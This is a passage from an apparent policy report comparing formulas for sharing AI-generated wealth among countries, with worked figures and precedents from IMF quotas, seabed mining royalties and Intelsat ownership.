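MacAskill would divide half of the reserve equally by country and half by population. If all 193 countries were in good standing and the project were worth $1 trillion:

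- India would get $0.26 billion from the country half and $8.87 billion from the population half. The total of $9.13 billion is 0.91% of the project, or $6.25 per person.
- Tuvalu would get $259 million from the country half and $58,000 from the population half. That is 0.026% of the project, or about $27,300 per person.

These figures are the values of stakes in the project. If the project paid out 5% of its value each year, an Indian's portion would bring in 31 cents and a Tuvaluan's $1,364. Tuvalu's stake would be worth nearly four times its annual GDP, while India's would be worth about 0.2% of India's GDP. The reserve is therefore an extremely strong inducement for Tuvalu and an almost negligible one for India.

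If the nine founding members took no share of the reserve, India's share would rise to $10.1 billion and Tuvalu's to $272 million. Each share depends on how many other countries qualify, so it isn't really fixed in advance, and India would also gain if another country lost its good standing. With the founders included again but China suspended, India would receive $10.98 billion instead of $9.13 billion. If India had a vote on China's standing, it would therefore have $1.85 billion to gain by voting against China. The treaty could avoid this by fixing each country's percentage at the start and putting a suspended country's portion into a separate fund.

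The 10% reserve is the only part of the division in MacAskill's Forethought note that treats people or countries equally. He gives the United States 52% because it dominates AI and probably would not accept less. He calls the small group of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but suggests there may be no other feasible way to get any international control over AGI.

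### Equal people or equal states

The simplest argument for dividing shares by population is that one person matters as much as another. Another is that if superintelligence might kill everyone, a Nigerian faces the same risk as an American, usually with less say in the matter, and so has as good a claim to compensation.

Another, weaker argument is that people everywhere wrote the text that developers used to train their models. English speakers wrote a disproportionate amount of it, so a formula that paid for text would favour the United States and Britain over Ethiopia.

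The United Nations gives each member one vote in the General Assembly on the principle of sovereign equality. Each government must also sign an AI agreement separately, and a developer trying to evade it needs only one country that has not signed. The Stimson Center quotes a related principle from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, under which countries must explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, "irrespective of their degree of economic or scientific development". The treaty has 113 parties but no formula for dividing the benefits, and the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Luxembourg have since given private companies rights to resources in space. A principle of common benefit may do little for poorer countries unless someone turns it into percentages.

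Dividing the pool equally among countries is a bad method. Nearly forty members of the United Nations have fewer than a million people each. Together they would receive almost a fifth of the pool, although only about one person in 650 worldwide lives in them. Tuvalu's share per person would be 150,000 times India's, which is hard to justify. The money would also do little to encourage restraint, since Tuvalu could not host a large data centre anyway.

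Dividing a small part of the money equally is easier to defend, because some costs of joining an agreement, such as paying inspectors and sending diplomats to meetings, do not fall in proportion to population. If sponsors divided 2% of the $100 billion equally, each state would get $10.4 million. That would easily cover Tuvalu's costs, and India would receive only about $345 million less than if the whole sum were divided by population.

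### Present proportions, need and contribution

Dividing by GDP keeps countries in roughly their present economic proportions, which appeals to governments that mainly fear falling behind. If AI made every economy ten times larger, none would have gained on the others, and no country would need to race to protect its position. The formula also gives more to countries that could lose more in wages, because a rich country has more wages for AI to replace.

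Dividing shares by economic size gives an American 72 times as much as a Nigerian at market exchange rates. Present incomes partly reflect talent and good policy, but also colonialism, oil deposits and luck. A temporary agreement might reasonably leave these differences alone. But if the pool came to be worth far more than the world now produces, the formula would extend the inequalities of 2025 to wealth that neither country had done much to earn.

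Need, by contrast, is a reason to give poorer countries more. On the logarithmic scale used earlier for the two great powers, an extra dollar is worth 1 / *y* to someone with income *y*. At market rates, average income is about $1,200 in Nigeria and $88,200 in the United States, so an extra dollar does about 72 times as much good in Nigeria. Someone who accepted this scale and cared only about total welfare would send the whole pool to the poorest people first.

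With the low-income weighting in the table, governments would have only a trivial incentive to keep their people poor. If average income in India rose by $1,000, its people would gain $1.46 trillion and the country's share would fall by about $220 million. A sharp cut-off would be more of a problem. If countries with average incomes below $5,000 received billions and those above it received nothing, a government near the line would have good reason to report a figure just below it. A more basic problem is that average income describes a country and not the people who get the money, so some of Nigeria's share might go to Nigerians who are richer than most Germans.

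A contribution formula would pay countries for whatever they provide that the agreement needs, such as chip-making machines, sites, customs enforcement or restraint. Plan A's payments to Canada and Mongolia are of this kind. Mongolia's contribution would be that China could easily invade it, and official statistics don't measure that kind of contribution.

Even ordinary contributions are hard to compare. Suppose a chip worth $30,000 requires a Dutch machine, a Taiwanese factory and an American design, none of which has a substitute. If any one country withdrew, there would be no chip, so each can claim to have contributed the full $30,000, and the claims total $90,000. In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed imagining the parties joining in every possible order and averaging what each adds on arrival. Whoever joins last adds $30,000 and the others add nothing. Each country comes last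 in a third of the orders, so each gets $10,000. This method is easy to apply to three indispensable parties, but an agreement with dozens of partly replaceable suppliers would need estimates that every supplier had a reason to dispute.

### Paying for leverage without giving up on equality

A state signs only if it expects to get at least as much by joining as by refusing (the participation condition). A fair formula may therefore give too little to the countries whose participation matters most. The two countries that could most easily race to develop AI on their own would get 43% of the pool if shares were based on market GDP, but 21% if they were based on population. Compared with the GDP formula, the population formula would give much more to countries such as Nigeria, Pakistan and Ethiopia, which could do little to obstruct an agreement today.

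The American figure is partly an accounting matter, because the United States would be getting back some of its own contribution. Suppose it put $90 billion into the pool and China put in $10 billion, roughly in line with the revenue of their leading AI firms. After receiving its share, the United States would pay a net $64 billion under the market GDP formula and $86 billion under the population formula. Washington would care about the $22 billion difference, but it would be a large net payer in both cases. China would gain about $7 billion under either formula.

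GDP is also a poor guide to leverage over AI. Under the market GDP formula, the Netherlands, home of ASML, would get about $1.1 billion. Italy, whose economy is twice as large, would get about twice as much despite having no company like ASML. Under the population formula, the Netherlands would get $222 million, less than 1% of ASML's annual sales. Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and others to bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and industrial rents if anyone tries to include them in Plan A, and none of the standard formulas would settle those terms.

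A mixture can bring in states with good alternatives while keeping most of the pool for people in general. Suppose the United States would refuse anything below $10 billion, Germany anything below $2 billion and India anything below $5 billion. The population formula would lose the United States and Germany, and the market GDP formula would lose India. If *c* is the portion divided by GDP and the rest goes by population, then:

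- the United States signs if 4.2 + 21.9*c* ≥ 10, so *c* must be at least 0.26
- Germany signs if 1.02 + 3.25*c* ≥ 2, so *c* must be at least 0.30
- India signs if 17.7 − 14.2*c* ≥ 5, so *c* can be at most 0.89.

With *c* at 0.31, all three countries sign. The United States gets $11.0 billion, Germany $2.03 billion and India $13.3 billion. Someone who favours equality between people should choose the smallest *c* at which all three sign, so about 30% would be divided according to GDP.

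The mixture wastes some money because it raises the share of every rich country to satisfy Germany. The sponsors could instead divide most of the pool by population and pay top-ups to the states that need them. If only the United States and Germany needed them, the top-ups would cost $7.1 billion. The remaining $92.9 billion would give India $16.5 billion and Nigeria $2.7 billion, compared with $13.3 billion and $2.1 billion under the mixture.

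Top-ups reward governments for looking reluctant. Germany and France would each say their minimum was $4 billion if they thought this would work. The best compromise is probably to divide the main pool by population, with a small equal share for each member to cover the costs of joining, and to pay top-ups only for contributions that auditors can check, such as the number of lithography machines a country withholds from non-members or the capacity of the data centres it opens to inspection. The Netherlands could earn these payments for its machines and Malaysia for its data centres, but France could not get one by threatening to leave.

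### How states could game the formula

If shares followed bargaining power directly, states would spend money on acquiring it, which can be very wasteful. In a standard model of a contest, two states compete for a pool of value *V*, spending *x* and *z* on chips, weapons or anything else that strengthens their position. The first state's share is *x* / (*x* + *z*), so its net gain is *Vx* / (*x* + *z*) − *x*. It increases its spending until another dollar brings in only a dollar, which happens when *Vz* / (*x* + *z*)² = 1. The second state does the same, so each spends *V* / 4. From a $100 billion pool, each gets $50 billion after spending $25 billion. If they had agreed to equal shares at the start, each would have received the same $50 billion without that expense.

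Plan A's supplement on space governance makes the same point about resources beyond Earth, a much larger prize. It warns that people who expected a division by bargaining power would compete for position during the intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself), when they should be cooperating to reduce its dangers. Yet the main scenario lets bargaining power decide which AI training practices to ban. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts this with the World Trade Organization's dispute system, which is supposed to allow outcomes that differ from what raw power would dictate. A formula for dividing AI wealth could likewise give countries shares that differ from what their bargaining power would win them.

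Each formula would tempt states to increase their shares in a different way. Under the population formula, a state could encourage births or inflate its census. The gain would hardly justify the effort at $12.15 per person, but at $25,000, the level at which Plan A's dividend for Americans starts, a government that invented a million citizens would gain $25 billion a year. Accurate population counts are already difficult to get. Nigeria last held a census in 2006, and its regions have long quarrelled over the results because population affects federal money and seats in parliament.

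Digital minds would be a far greater problem. If future law treated some AI systems or copies of human minds as persons, a country with spare chips could quickly create a billion of them. Adding a billion to the American population would raise the country's share from 4.2% to 14.6% and reduce every other country's share. Counting all copies of one mind as a single claimant would remove the incentive to copy. But the copies might lead separate lives and have separate needs, and somebody would have to decide how different two minds must be to count separately.

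GDP is easier to inflate than it looks, sometimes without dishonesty. In 2014 Nigeria updated its statistics to count industries such as telecommunications and film properly, which raised its measured GDP by 89%. Ireland at first reported growth of 26% for 2015, mostly because multinational companies had moved assets there on paper. AI companies could do the same with their models, and a country that attracted them would gain a bigger share of the pool as well as the tax revenue. PPP figures depend on surveys of local prices, and when the World Bank revised its figures in 2007, its estimate of China's economy at PPP fell by about 40%.

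Giving every country an equal share rewards countries for splitting. If Belgium became two countries, they would receive two shares, while two countries that merged would lose one. A share of $518 million would not break up a stable country, but a $10 trillion pool would pay each state $52 billion a year, enough to change the debate over independence in Scotland or Catalonia. It would also give diplomatic recognition a monetary value in places such as Kosovo. A simple rule that successor states must divide the original country's share largely solves this problem. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, its two successors divided most federal property two to one, roughly in line with their populations. MacAskill's reserve would need such a rule for the half that it distributes equally by country.

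### Fixing the baseline date

A treaty can remove many of these incentives by calculating the shares once, from figures for a single date. New births, copied minds and clever accounting would then not increase a country's share. The date should already be in the past when negotiators first propose it. If they announced in December 2026 that shares would depend on the computing power each country had in 2028, governments would buy chips for the next two years. With a 2025 baseline, those purchases would not affect their shares.

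A fixed GDP baseline also insures countries against falling behind, which an updated one does not. Suppose AI makes the American economy grow until it produces 60% of world GDP. If shares followed current GDP, the American share of the pool would rise from 26% to 60%, and the countries left behind would get smaller shares as their need grew. Under a 2025 baseline, the American share would stay at 26%.

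A GDP baseline fixes each country's share according to the size of its economy on a chosen date. In 2000 China produced about 3.6% of world GDP at market rates. If governments had fixed shares then, China would now receive less than a quarter of what a 2025 baseline would provide. A government that expects its country's share of world GDP to grow will therefore resist a GDP baseline, and India probably has the most to lose.

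Population changes more slowly, but over decades the effect is still large. United Nations projections from 2024 put the population in 2050 at about 359 million in Nigeria and 1.26 billion in China. If shares were fixed at 2025 levels, the same $100 billion pool would then provide $8.06 per person in Nigeria and $13.69 in China, although both started at $12.15. If shares were updated as populations changed, everyone would get $10.35. Fixed population shares held by states stop providing equal amounts per person as soon as populations change at different rates. They also don't adjust for migration, so a country that took in ten million refugees would get nothing extra for them.

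Giving the claims to people alive in 2025, who could pass them on to their children, would account for migration but not births, because an only child would inherit twice as much as a child with one sibling if both sets of parents held equal claims.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary and delaying decisions about space, to avoid forcing civilisation onto one path. For shares, this suggests a baseline with an expiry date. But each government would then try to strengthen its position before the next negotiation, which would bring back the contest. An automatic update is safer. A treaty could recalculate population shares every ten years from figures checked by outside statisticians, and limit how far any state's share could move. A limit of one tenth would let Nigeria's share rise from 2.9% to 3.2% at the first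 update. Shares could then keep up with most real population growth, but inventing census figures would be much less rewarding. The treaty would also have to define who counts as a person before anyone started copying minds.

### Plan A's auctions and permits

Plan A divides different things by different rules, and for resources in space it considers auctions. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the team moved its material on "what type of auction you use to determine who gets how many galaxies" out of the main text, for fear of putting off policymakers in Washington. An auction gives each resource to whoever will pay the most, so its fairness depends on how much the bidders have to spend. If people bid with their existing wealth, the result resembles division by economic size. If everyone received an equal amount of a special bidding currency, the result would be closer to division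 by population, except that people could choose what they wanted.

The epilogue also includes a contribution formula, a plan to give 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically. As usual with such schemes, people who knew about the prize in advance would try to look altruistic, and the judges would have enormous power. A state's restraint is easier to verify than a person's altruism, because inspectors can at least check whether the state trained a forbidden model.

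Computing power is the most immediate thing to divide. In the scenario Kokotajlo describes in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic growth becomes so fast that countries agree to limit it to about one doubling a year, using a cap-and-trade system for compute and robots. Governments set a total, anyone who wants to add machines needs a permit, and governments pay out the huge permit revenue to their citizens. Kokotajlo says the scenario is vague about how much power each country ends up with, but the division of permits would largely determine this.

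The two obvious rules lead to very different worlds. Suppose the United States starts with 75 units of compute out of 100 and China with 10, close to their present shares, and the total doubles every year. If each country gets permits in proportion to what it already has, the United States still has 75% after three years. If countries get permits for new machines in proportion to population, and use all of them at home, the figures change quickly:

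| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World total | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| United States | 75 (75%) | 79 (40%) | 88 (22%) | 105 (13%) |
| China | 10 (10%) | 27 (14%) | 62 (15%) | 131 (16%) |

Under one rule, China would overtake the United States in the third year, and no American president is likely to sign an agreement that allows this. China would have little reason to accept the other rule, which would preserve an American lead of more than seven to one indefinitely.

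Trade in permits could avoid this problem, because a country could earn income from compute without hosting it. India could receive permits for 17.7% of new compute and sell most of them to companies that wanted to build in Texas. The data centres would stay mostly where they are, and India would earn money from their growth, much as it would from an assured share with a population formula. The United States could accept this more easily than a transfer of computing power, especially if the treaty limited how many permits its rivals could use themselves. It would still have to let the payments leave the country every year, and an American government could stop recognising foreign permits and build whatever it liked on its own territory.

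## Formulas that treaties and institutions already use

Trade in AI permits would be new, but governments have often divided money or ownership by formula. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) distributes reserve assets this way. Members of the International Seabed Authority have debated formulas for sharing mining royalties, and the satellite organisation Intelsat used two rules to divide its ownership.

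### How the IMF calculates quotas

The IMF lends to countries that are struggling to pay their foreign bills. Each of its 191 members has a quota, which determines its required contribution, most of its votes and its share of any general allocation of reserve assets. The IMF (2026) restated these functions in April, when its ministerial committee endorsed principles for reforming the system.

IMF staff calculate each member's share in proportion to

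(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)<sup>0.95</sup>

Each variable is the member's percentage of the world total. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, explains what they measure:

- GDP is 60% GDP at market exchange rates and 40% GDP at purchasing power parity.
- Openness is the sum of a country's payments to and receipts from the rest of the world for goods, services, income and transfers.
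- Variability is how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, which indicates how likely it is to need a loan.
- Reserves are its average holdings of foreign currency and gold over twelve months.

The exponent of 0.95 is a compression factor, which slightly narrows the gap between large and small economies. If one country's score is 1,000 times another's, its calculated share is only about 708 times as large. (The Atlantic Council prints 0.95 as a multiplier, which would leave the ratio at 1,000.)

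The 60/40 mixture is a compromise over how to measure GDP. With the 2025 figures used in the previous section, it gives the United States 21.6% of world GDP and China 17.8%, a much smaller gap than at market rates alone.

The formula guides negotiations but does not decide them. IMF staff put new data into it every year, but members' actual shares still come from a review that ended in 2010. The United States has 17.4% and China has 6.4%, far less than China's weight in the world economy. Researchers at Boston University argue that only a new formula or a special increase for China would correct this. If China's share rose to 12%, other members' shares would have to fall, and a proportional reduction would bring the American share down to 16.4%.

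### The $650 billion allocation of 2021

In August 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the IMF created reserve assets worth about $650 billion and distributed them according to quotas. These assets, called special drawing rights (SDRs), can be exchanged for dollars, euros and other major currencies held by other members. The IMF (2021) announced that about $275 billion would go to emerging and developing countries, including $21 billion to low-income ones. ECDPM (2022), a European think tank, published a breakdown:

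| | Portion of the total | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 58% | 375 |
| Emerging and developing countries | 42% | 275 |
| Africa | 5.2% | 33.7 |
| United States | 17.4% | 113.3 |

The United States received more than three times as much as the whole of Africa, which had about 18% of the world's population. Ethiopia's quota gave it about $410 million, or $3.40 per person, compared with $340 per American. But the money was worth as much as 6% of GDP in some low-income countries.

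An allocation is also less generous than a gift of the same size. A country that keeps its SDRs pays nothing overall, but one that spends them pays interest on the amount spent. Ethiopia's allocation was therefore something like a permanent overdraft, on which the interest rate rose from 0.05% in August 2021 to about 4% two years later.

Rich countries could be relaxed about the formula because the 2021 SDR allocation required no new taxes. American law also let the Treasury vote for it without asking Congress, as long as the US share did not exceed the US quota. That share was 79.5 billion SDRs, just under the quota of 83 billion. A government that wanted to share AI revenue would probably need a vote in its legislature, so the speed of the 2021 allocation is a poor guide to how quickly AI payments could start.

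Some rich countries offered to pass on part of what they had received. According to the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, they proposed to raise Africa's total to $100 billion. ECDPM counted $45 billion of pledges by January 2022. China promised about a quarter of its allocation and the Netherlands 3%. Most of this money was to be lent to poorer countries through IMF trusts. Voluntary sharing partly offset the formula's results, but the recipients had no right to the money.

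Members did not have to do anything in return for the allocation itself, but they needed a government that other members recognised. The Taliban took Kabul eight days before the allocation, and the IMF blocked Afghanistan's access to its SDRs because members did not agree on who governed the country.

IMF quotas fix each country's portion of any allocation of special drawing rights, but they do not entitle countries to further allocations. A new allocation needs 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, enough to block it. The IMF system therefore meets the definition of an assured share only in part, because it specifies who holds a share and what portion they receive but does not guarantee a pool to divide.

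### Quota reform in 2026

Even an increase that leaves everyone's share unchanged has been difficult. In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved a 50% rise in every quota, which would take the total from about 476 billion SDRs to 715 billion. It takes effect only when members with 85% of the quotas consent, so the United States can block this too. In April 2026 the United States still had not ratified the increase (Bretton Woods Project, *IMFC Chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026*, 2026). In May the IMF's board extended the consent period by another six months (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026), to 15 November (Yaregal, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*, 2026).

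Changing the shares will be harder. Members disagree about whether the 2008 formula is still suitable, according to the principles that ministers endorsed in April. The IMF says members have agreed to work on a new one. A note from the G20 presidency lists the main options, including dropping variability, giving GDP more weight and changing the compression factor. Setting the factor to 1 would help the largest economies, while a lower figure would help small ones. Each change would have identifiable winners and losers, and the losers can refuse to consent.

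### The common heritage of the seabed

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the "common heritage of mankind". This area covers about half the world's ocean floor, and parts of it are rich in nickel, cobalt and other metals. No state may claim it, and companies can mine there only under contract with the International Seabed Authority. Mining there must benefit humanity as a whole. Article 140 requires the Authority to share the financial benefits equitably and without discrimination, as Southern Fried Science's *What I'm watching for at this month's ISA meeting* explains.

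The Convention leaves the percentages to the Authority. Its Finance Committee has worked on them since 2018, and the International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) describes the results. Royalties would first cover the Authority's running costs. Some would then go into a fund for developing countries whose mineral exports had suffered from seabed mining, and the members would share whatever was left. An AI agreement could include a similar fund to compensate countries that lost export industries to automation.

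Let *P<sub>i</sub>* be a country's percentage of the members' total population, *y<sub>i</sub>* its average income and *y* the average across all members. The committee considered three formulas:

- an original formula, with shares in proportion to *P<sub>i</sub>* × *y* / *y<sub>i</sub>*
- the original formula with a floor and a ceiling
- a geometric mean formula, with shares in proportion to the square root of *P<sub>i</sub>* × *y* / *y<sub>i</sub>*.

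The square root makes an enormous difference to India:

| | Population, % of members' total | Average income | Original formula | Square-root formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20.51 | $1,916 | 27.7% | 7.2% |
| China | 21.23 | $9,320 | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| DR Congo | 1.25 | $500 | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| Pakistan | 3.19 | $1,535 | 5.4% | 3.2% |
| Tuvalu | under 0.01 | $5,475 | under 0.001% | 0.0125% |

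(The Authority prints 0.10% for DR Congo under the original formula, but its own figures give 6.5%.)

The Authority found that the square-root formula produced the least inequality and the greatest welfare. But its inequality chart compares countries, not people, and the formula puts people in large countries at a disadvantage. Average income in Pakistan is about 20% lower than in India, so under the original formula a Pakistani would get 25% more than an Indian. Under the square-root formula, a Pakistani would get nearly three times as much as an Indian. The square-root formula also rewards countries for splitting up, since four equal parts of a country would together receive twice as much as the whole.

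When the Authority made the original formula more generous to poor countries by doubling the exponent on relative income, more countries lost than gained, because the extra money went to a few very poor ones. A majority of members could therefore vote against a formula that was better for the world's poorest people.

### Why the seabed has paid nothing

No seabed mining company has paid royalties, because commercial mining under the Authority has not begun. According to a February report from Greenpeace (2026), the Authority had not approved any commercial mining contract or adopted the rules that would govern one. Its Council and most states agreed that mining could not begin without those rules, and questions about environmental damage were also unresolved. In April 2025, the Finance Committee was still receiving advice on how to divide royalties, more than forty years after states agreed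 in the Convention to share them.

The first payments would probably be tiny. Suppose mining raised $50 million a year, and $20 million went to running costs and the compensation fund. Under the square-root formula, India would receive about $2.2 million of the remaining $30 million, or less than a fifth of a cent per person. Tuvalu would receive $3,750. Bombaka and Tippet conclude in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* that current proposals would give developing countries virtually nothing and a few companies most of the value. Greenpeace, which opposes seabed mining, commissioned their study, but the Authority also expects very small payments at first.

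Instead of paying governments, the Authority could put the money into a proposed Seabed Sustainability Fund, which would invest in deep-sea research, training and conservation. At meetings in December 2021 many delegations liked the idea, but some wanted to spend the fund on research alone and others on problems such as climate change and infectious disease. A fund can spread income over generations and avoid thousands of trivial payments. But it gives each government much less to count as its own, so it would do little to persuade a reluctant state to join.

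Article 82 of the Convention does set a percentage. Countries that extract oil, gas or minerals from their continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore must pay other members, through the Authority, a share of the value of what they produce, regardless of profit. They pay nothing for the first five years at a site, then 1%, rising by one percentage point a year to 7%. Developing countries that import the mineral they extract are exempt. Canada's Bay du Nord oil project, which many lawyers expect to be the first test of the rule, has not yet produced any oil.

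The United States never joined the Convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. A company that mined with such a licence instead of the Authority's would owe the Authority no royalties. Members of the Convention can object, but their promise to share the common heritage does not bind the United States, the country most willing to mine it. An AI agreement would have the same problem if a frontier state stayed out.

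### Intelsat's original quotas

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's AI project, gave its members ownership. Its founding treaty of August 1964, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 19 prospective owners. Each country took part through its government or a telecommunications body. The American owner was Comsat, a private company Congress had created for the purpose.

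The quotas broadly followed forecasts of international telephone traffic. The United States had 61%, the United Kingdom 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Canada 3.75%. The Vatican had the smallest quota, 0.05%. Each member paid its percentage of the system's estimated cost of $200 million, so the United States owed $122 million and the Vatican $100,000. In return, members owned the satellites, received income from them and voted in proportion to their quotas.

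Several rules made American dominance easier to accept. The most important decisions needed the support of members whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's by at least 12.5 points, so Comsat could block them but not take them alone. When bids for equipment were equally good, the managers had to spread contracts among member countries roughly in proportion to their quotas, so a French aerospace firm could benefit as well as the French telephone service. The arrangement was also temporary, and the members were supposed to replace it by 1970.

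All 19 original owners were industrialised countries except the Vatican. Any other member of the International Telecommunication Union could join on financial terms set by Intelsat's governing committee, and the existing owners' quotas would shrink to make room. Nigeria and Pakistan joined in 1965. But the newcomers' original quotas could not exceed 17% in total. Even if they bought all of this, the American quota would fall from 61% to 50.6% (83% of 61%), so the United States would keep its majority however many countries joined.

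### Ownership according to use

Permanent agreements replaced the quotas from February 1973. As the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981) sets out, each member's share of the investment corresponded to its share of the system's use. Under the accompanying agreement between INTELSAT's owners, the organisation recalculated the shares every March from what each member had paid to use the satellites over the previous six months. No member's share could fall below 0.05%, even if it did not use the satellites.

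Members whose share rose had to buy the extra portion from those whose share fell, at book value (the original cost of the assets minus depreciation and debts). If the system had a book value of $400 million and Brazil's share rose from 1% to 2%, Brazil would pay $4 million. A member could ask to keep a smaller share if others were willing to take more, which protected a country whose telephone traffic was growing faster than its budget.

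Users paid the same charges however much of the system they owned. After covering its costs, Intelsat returned capital to its owners and paid them for the use of their money, at a rate close to world interest rates plus an allowance for risk. Negotiators at a 1969 conference noted that the charges to users would compensate owners whenever use and ownership diverged between adjustments, according to INTELSAT's *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969).

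The American share fell as other countries' traffic grew. By 1996 it was 19%, still the largest among 139 members, according to GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996). The United States had given up majority ownership, but it was paid for what it sold and had to supply much less of the capital.

Owners also gained in other ways. Many were telephone monopolies that could keep rival satellite companies out of their home markets, and GAO cites an analysis finding that they generally charged large markups on Intelsat's services. The main benefit for many developing countries was the service itself, and they were the most reluctant to change the organisation because they doubted private companies would serve them. An American Treasury official replied that no private company had ever refused service to a country.

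The United States later helped dismantle Intelsat, the system it had started. The Intelsat treaty required members to ensure that separate satellite systems would not cause the organisation significant economic harm, but in 1984 the United States authorised private competitors. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) proposed denying Intelsat direct access to American customers until it became a private company, which it did in 2001. The United States no longer had a majority of the shares, but it still had power over Intelsat because it had the most valuable market. A frontier state that gave away part of its AI industry could keep similar power.

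### Who gained, and what they did to earn it

The IMF and seabed formulas would divide the same money very differently. From a pool of $100 billion, current IMF quotas would give the United States $17.4 billion, India $2.8 billion and the Netherlands $1.8 billion. The square-root formula would give India $7.2 billion. If the United States joined the Seabed Authority, it would get roughly $0.6 billion, and the Netherlands would get about $0.15 billion.

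| | Who gained most | What made the formula acceptable | Did money flow? | What earned a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF allocation | Rich countries in dollars, some poor ones relative to GDP | It followed existing quotas and needed no new taxes | Yes, $650 billion | Membership |
| Seabed royalties | Nobody so far | Members agreed on a principle but no final formula | No | Membership, which includes a duty not to mine outside the regime |
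| Intelsat | Heavy users and national telephone monopolies | Members paid for what they owned, and shares followed use | Yes, returns on investment | Investment and use |

The formulas that have paid out favoured countries that were already rich or had put in capital, while those that favour poor countries have never had money to divide. The three cases include no example of rich countries accepting a more equal division when large sums were at stake, but three cases are too few to prove that rich countries would reject one for AI wealth.

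Of the three, the seabed regime comes closest to paying for restraint, because its members give up the right to mine on their own. But it would pay Mongolia, which has no coast, by the same formula as Japan, which has the technology to mine, and it would pay nothing extra to a country that turned down a profitable project. The IMF and Intelsat are even less useful as models for rewarding a country for something it does not do.

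Intelsat's pricing rule is more useful. Suppose an AI project had a book value of $1 trillion and a market value of $10 trillion. A country that could buy 1% at book value would pay $10 billion for a stake worth $100 billion, which would be a strong inducement to join. Intelsat's owners could accept such sales because their returns were limited, so a share was unlikely to be worth many times its cost. Investors in an AI project with uncapped profits would lose $90 billion on such a sale, and would probably insist on the market price unless the treaty had set the pricing rule before they invested.

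## Who holds the share, whether it can be sold, and whether it carries a vote

Intelsat's owners were governments and telephone companies, so an ordinary Nigerian gained from Nigeria's stake only if the telephone service improved or the treasury spent the income well. An AI agreement could instead pay individuals. It would also have to specify whether holders could sell their shares, and whether a share gave them any say over the AI that produced the money.

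### Governments or individuals

A government can buy things that its citizens can't buy separately. India's portion of a $100 billion pool could pay for power stations, but split among all Indians it would buy each of them a few meals. The government is the only sensible holder of very small shares, because delivering the 31 cents a year that MacAskill's reserve might pay each Indian could cost more than 31 cents.

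The objection is that a government with plenty of income from oil, aid or an AI dividend has less need to please its own people. It can pay supporters and police without relying on taxes, which require a productive and fairly cooperative population.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong link between oil exports and authoritarian rule. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil producers may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. They followed individual countries over time, using data from as early as 1800, and found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed those data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil has hindered moves to democracy only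 since the 1970s, when governments took over the industry and began to collect profits that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the harm comes from the government's control of the money.

Aid may have a similar effect. *The Curse of Aid* (Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2008) studied 108 recipient countries from 1960 to 1999. If a country's aid over five years reached the 75th percentile relative to GDP, its score on a 10-point democracy index fell by half a point to one point. But donors may also send more money to countries whose politics are getting worse.

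*The Political Resource Curse* (2013), a study of Brazilian towns by Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, largely avoids this problem. Federal rules in Brazil entitle a town of 10,189 people to a third more money than a town of 10,188 in the same state, with similar jumps at higher populations. The study compared towns just above and just below these thresholds, which should otherwise be alike, using audits of towns chosen by lottery. The extra money increased corruption and attracted less educated candidates for mayor. This is good evidence that unearned revenue can damage a government, but it doesn't show whether such revenue leads rulers to abolish elections, since mayors can't do that.

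Most of the shares proposed so far are too small for this to matter. If MacAskill's project paid out 5% of its value each year, India's government would gain about 0.01% of GDP. Tuvalu's would gain about 18%, but Tuvalu already depends largely on fishing licences and foreign aid and is still a democracy. Plan A's dividend for Americans is much larger. If every government received $25,000 per citizen, nearly all of them would depend on unearned income, at a time when AI had made their citizens' work much less necessary.

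Paying individuals avoids some of these problems, but their share may still not be assured, even if they can vote and go to court. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, which cut the payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend depends on the legislature's annual budget.

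Direct payment doesn't necessarily weaken an authoritarian government either. In 2010 Iran began paying almost everyone about $45 a month to compensate for higher fuel prices. The government stayed in power and left the payment unchanged for more than a decade, while inflation destroyed most of its value. *The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income* (Ahmed, 2012) examined 97 countries between 1975 and 2004 and found that both aid and remittances, money migrants send home to their families, helped autocratic governments survive. Ahmed argues that when households have more money of their own, a government can cut services and use the savings to reward supporters.

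The state may also decide who qualifies as a recipient. Myanmar denies citizenship to most of its Rohingya minority, so a dividend for citizens would exclude them. An outside body could keep its own register, but it would need access to the country and would hold personal data on everyone living there.

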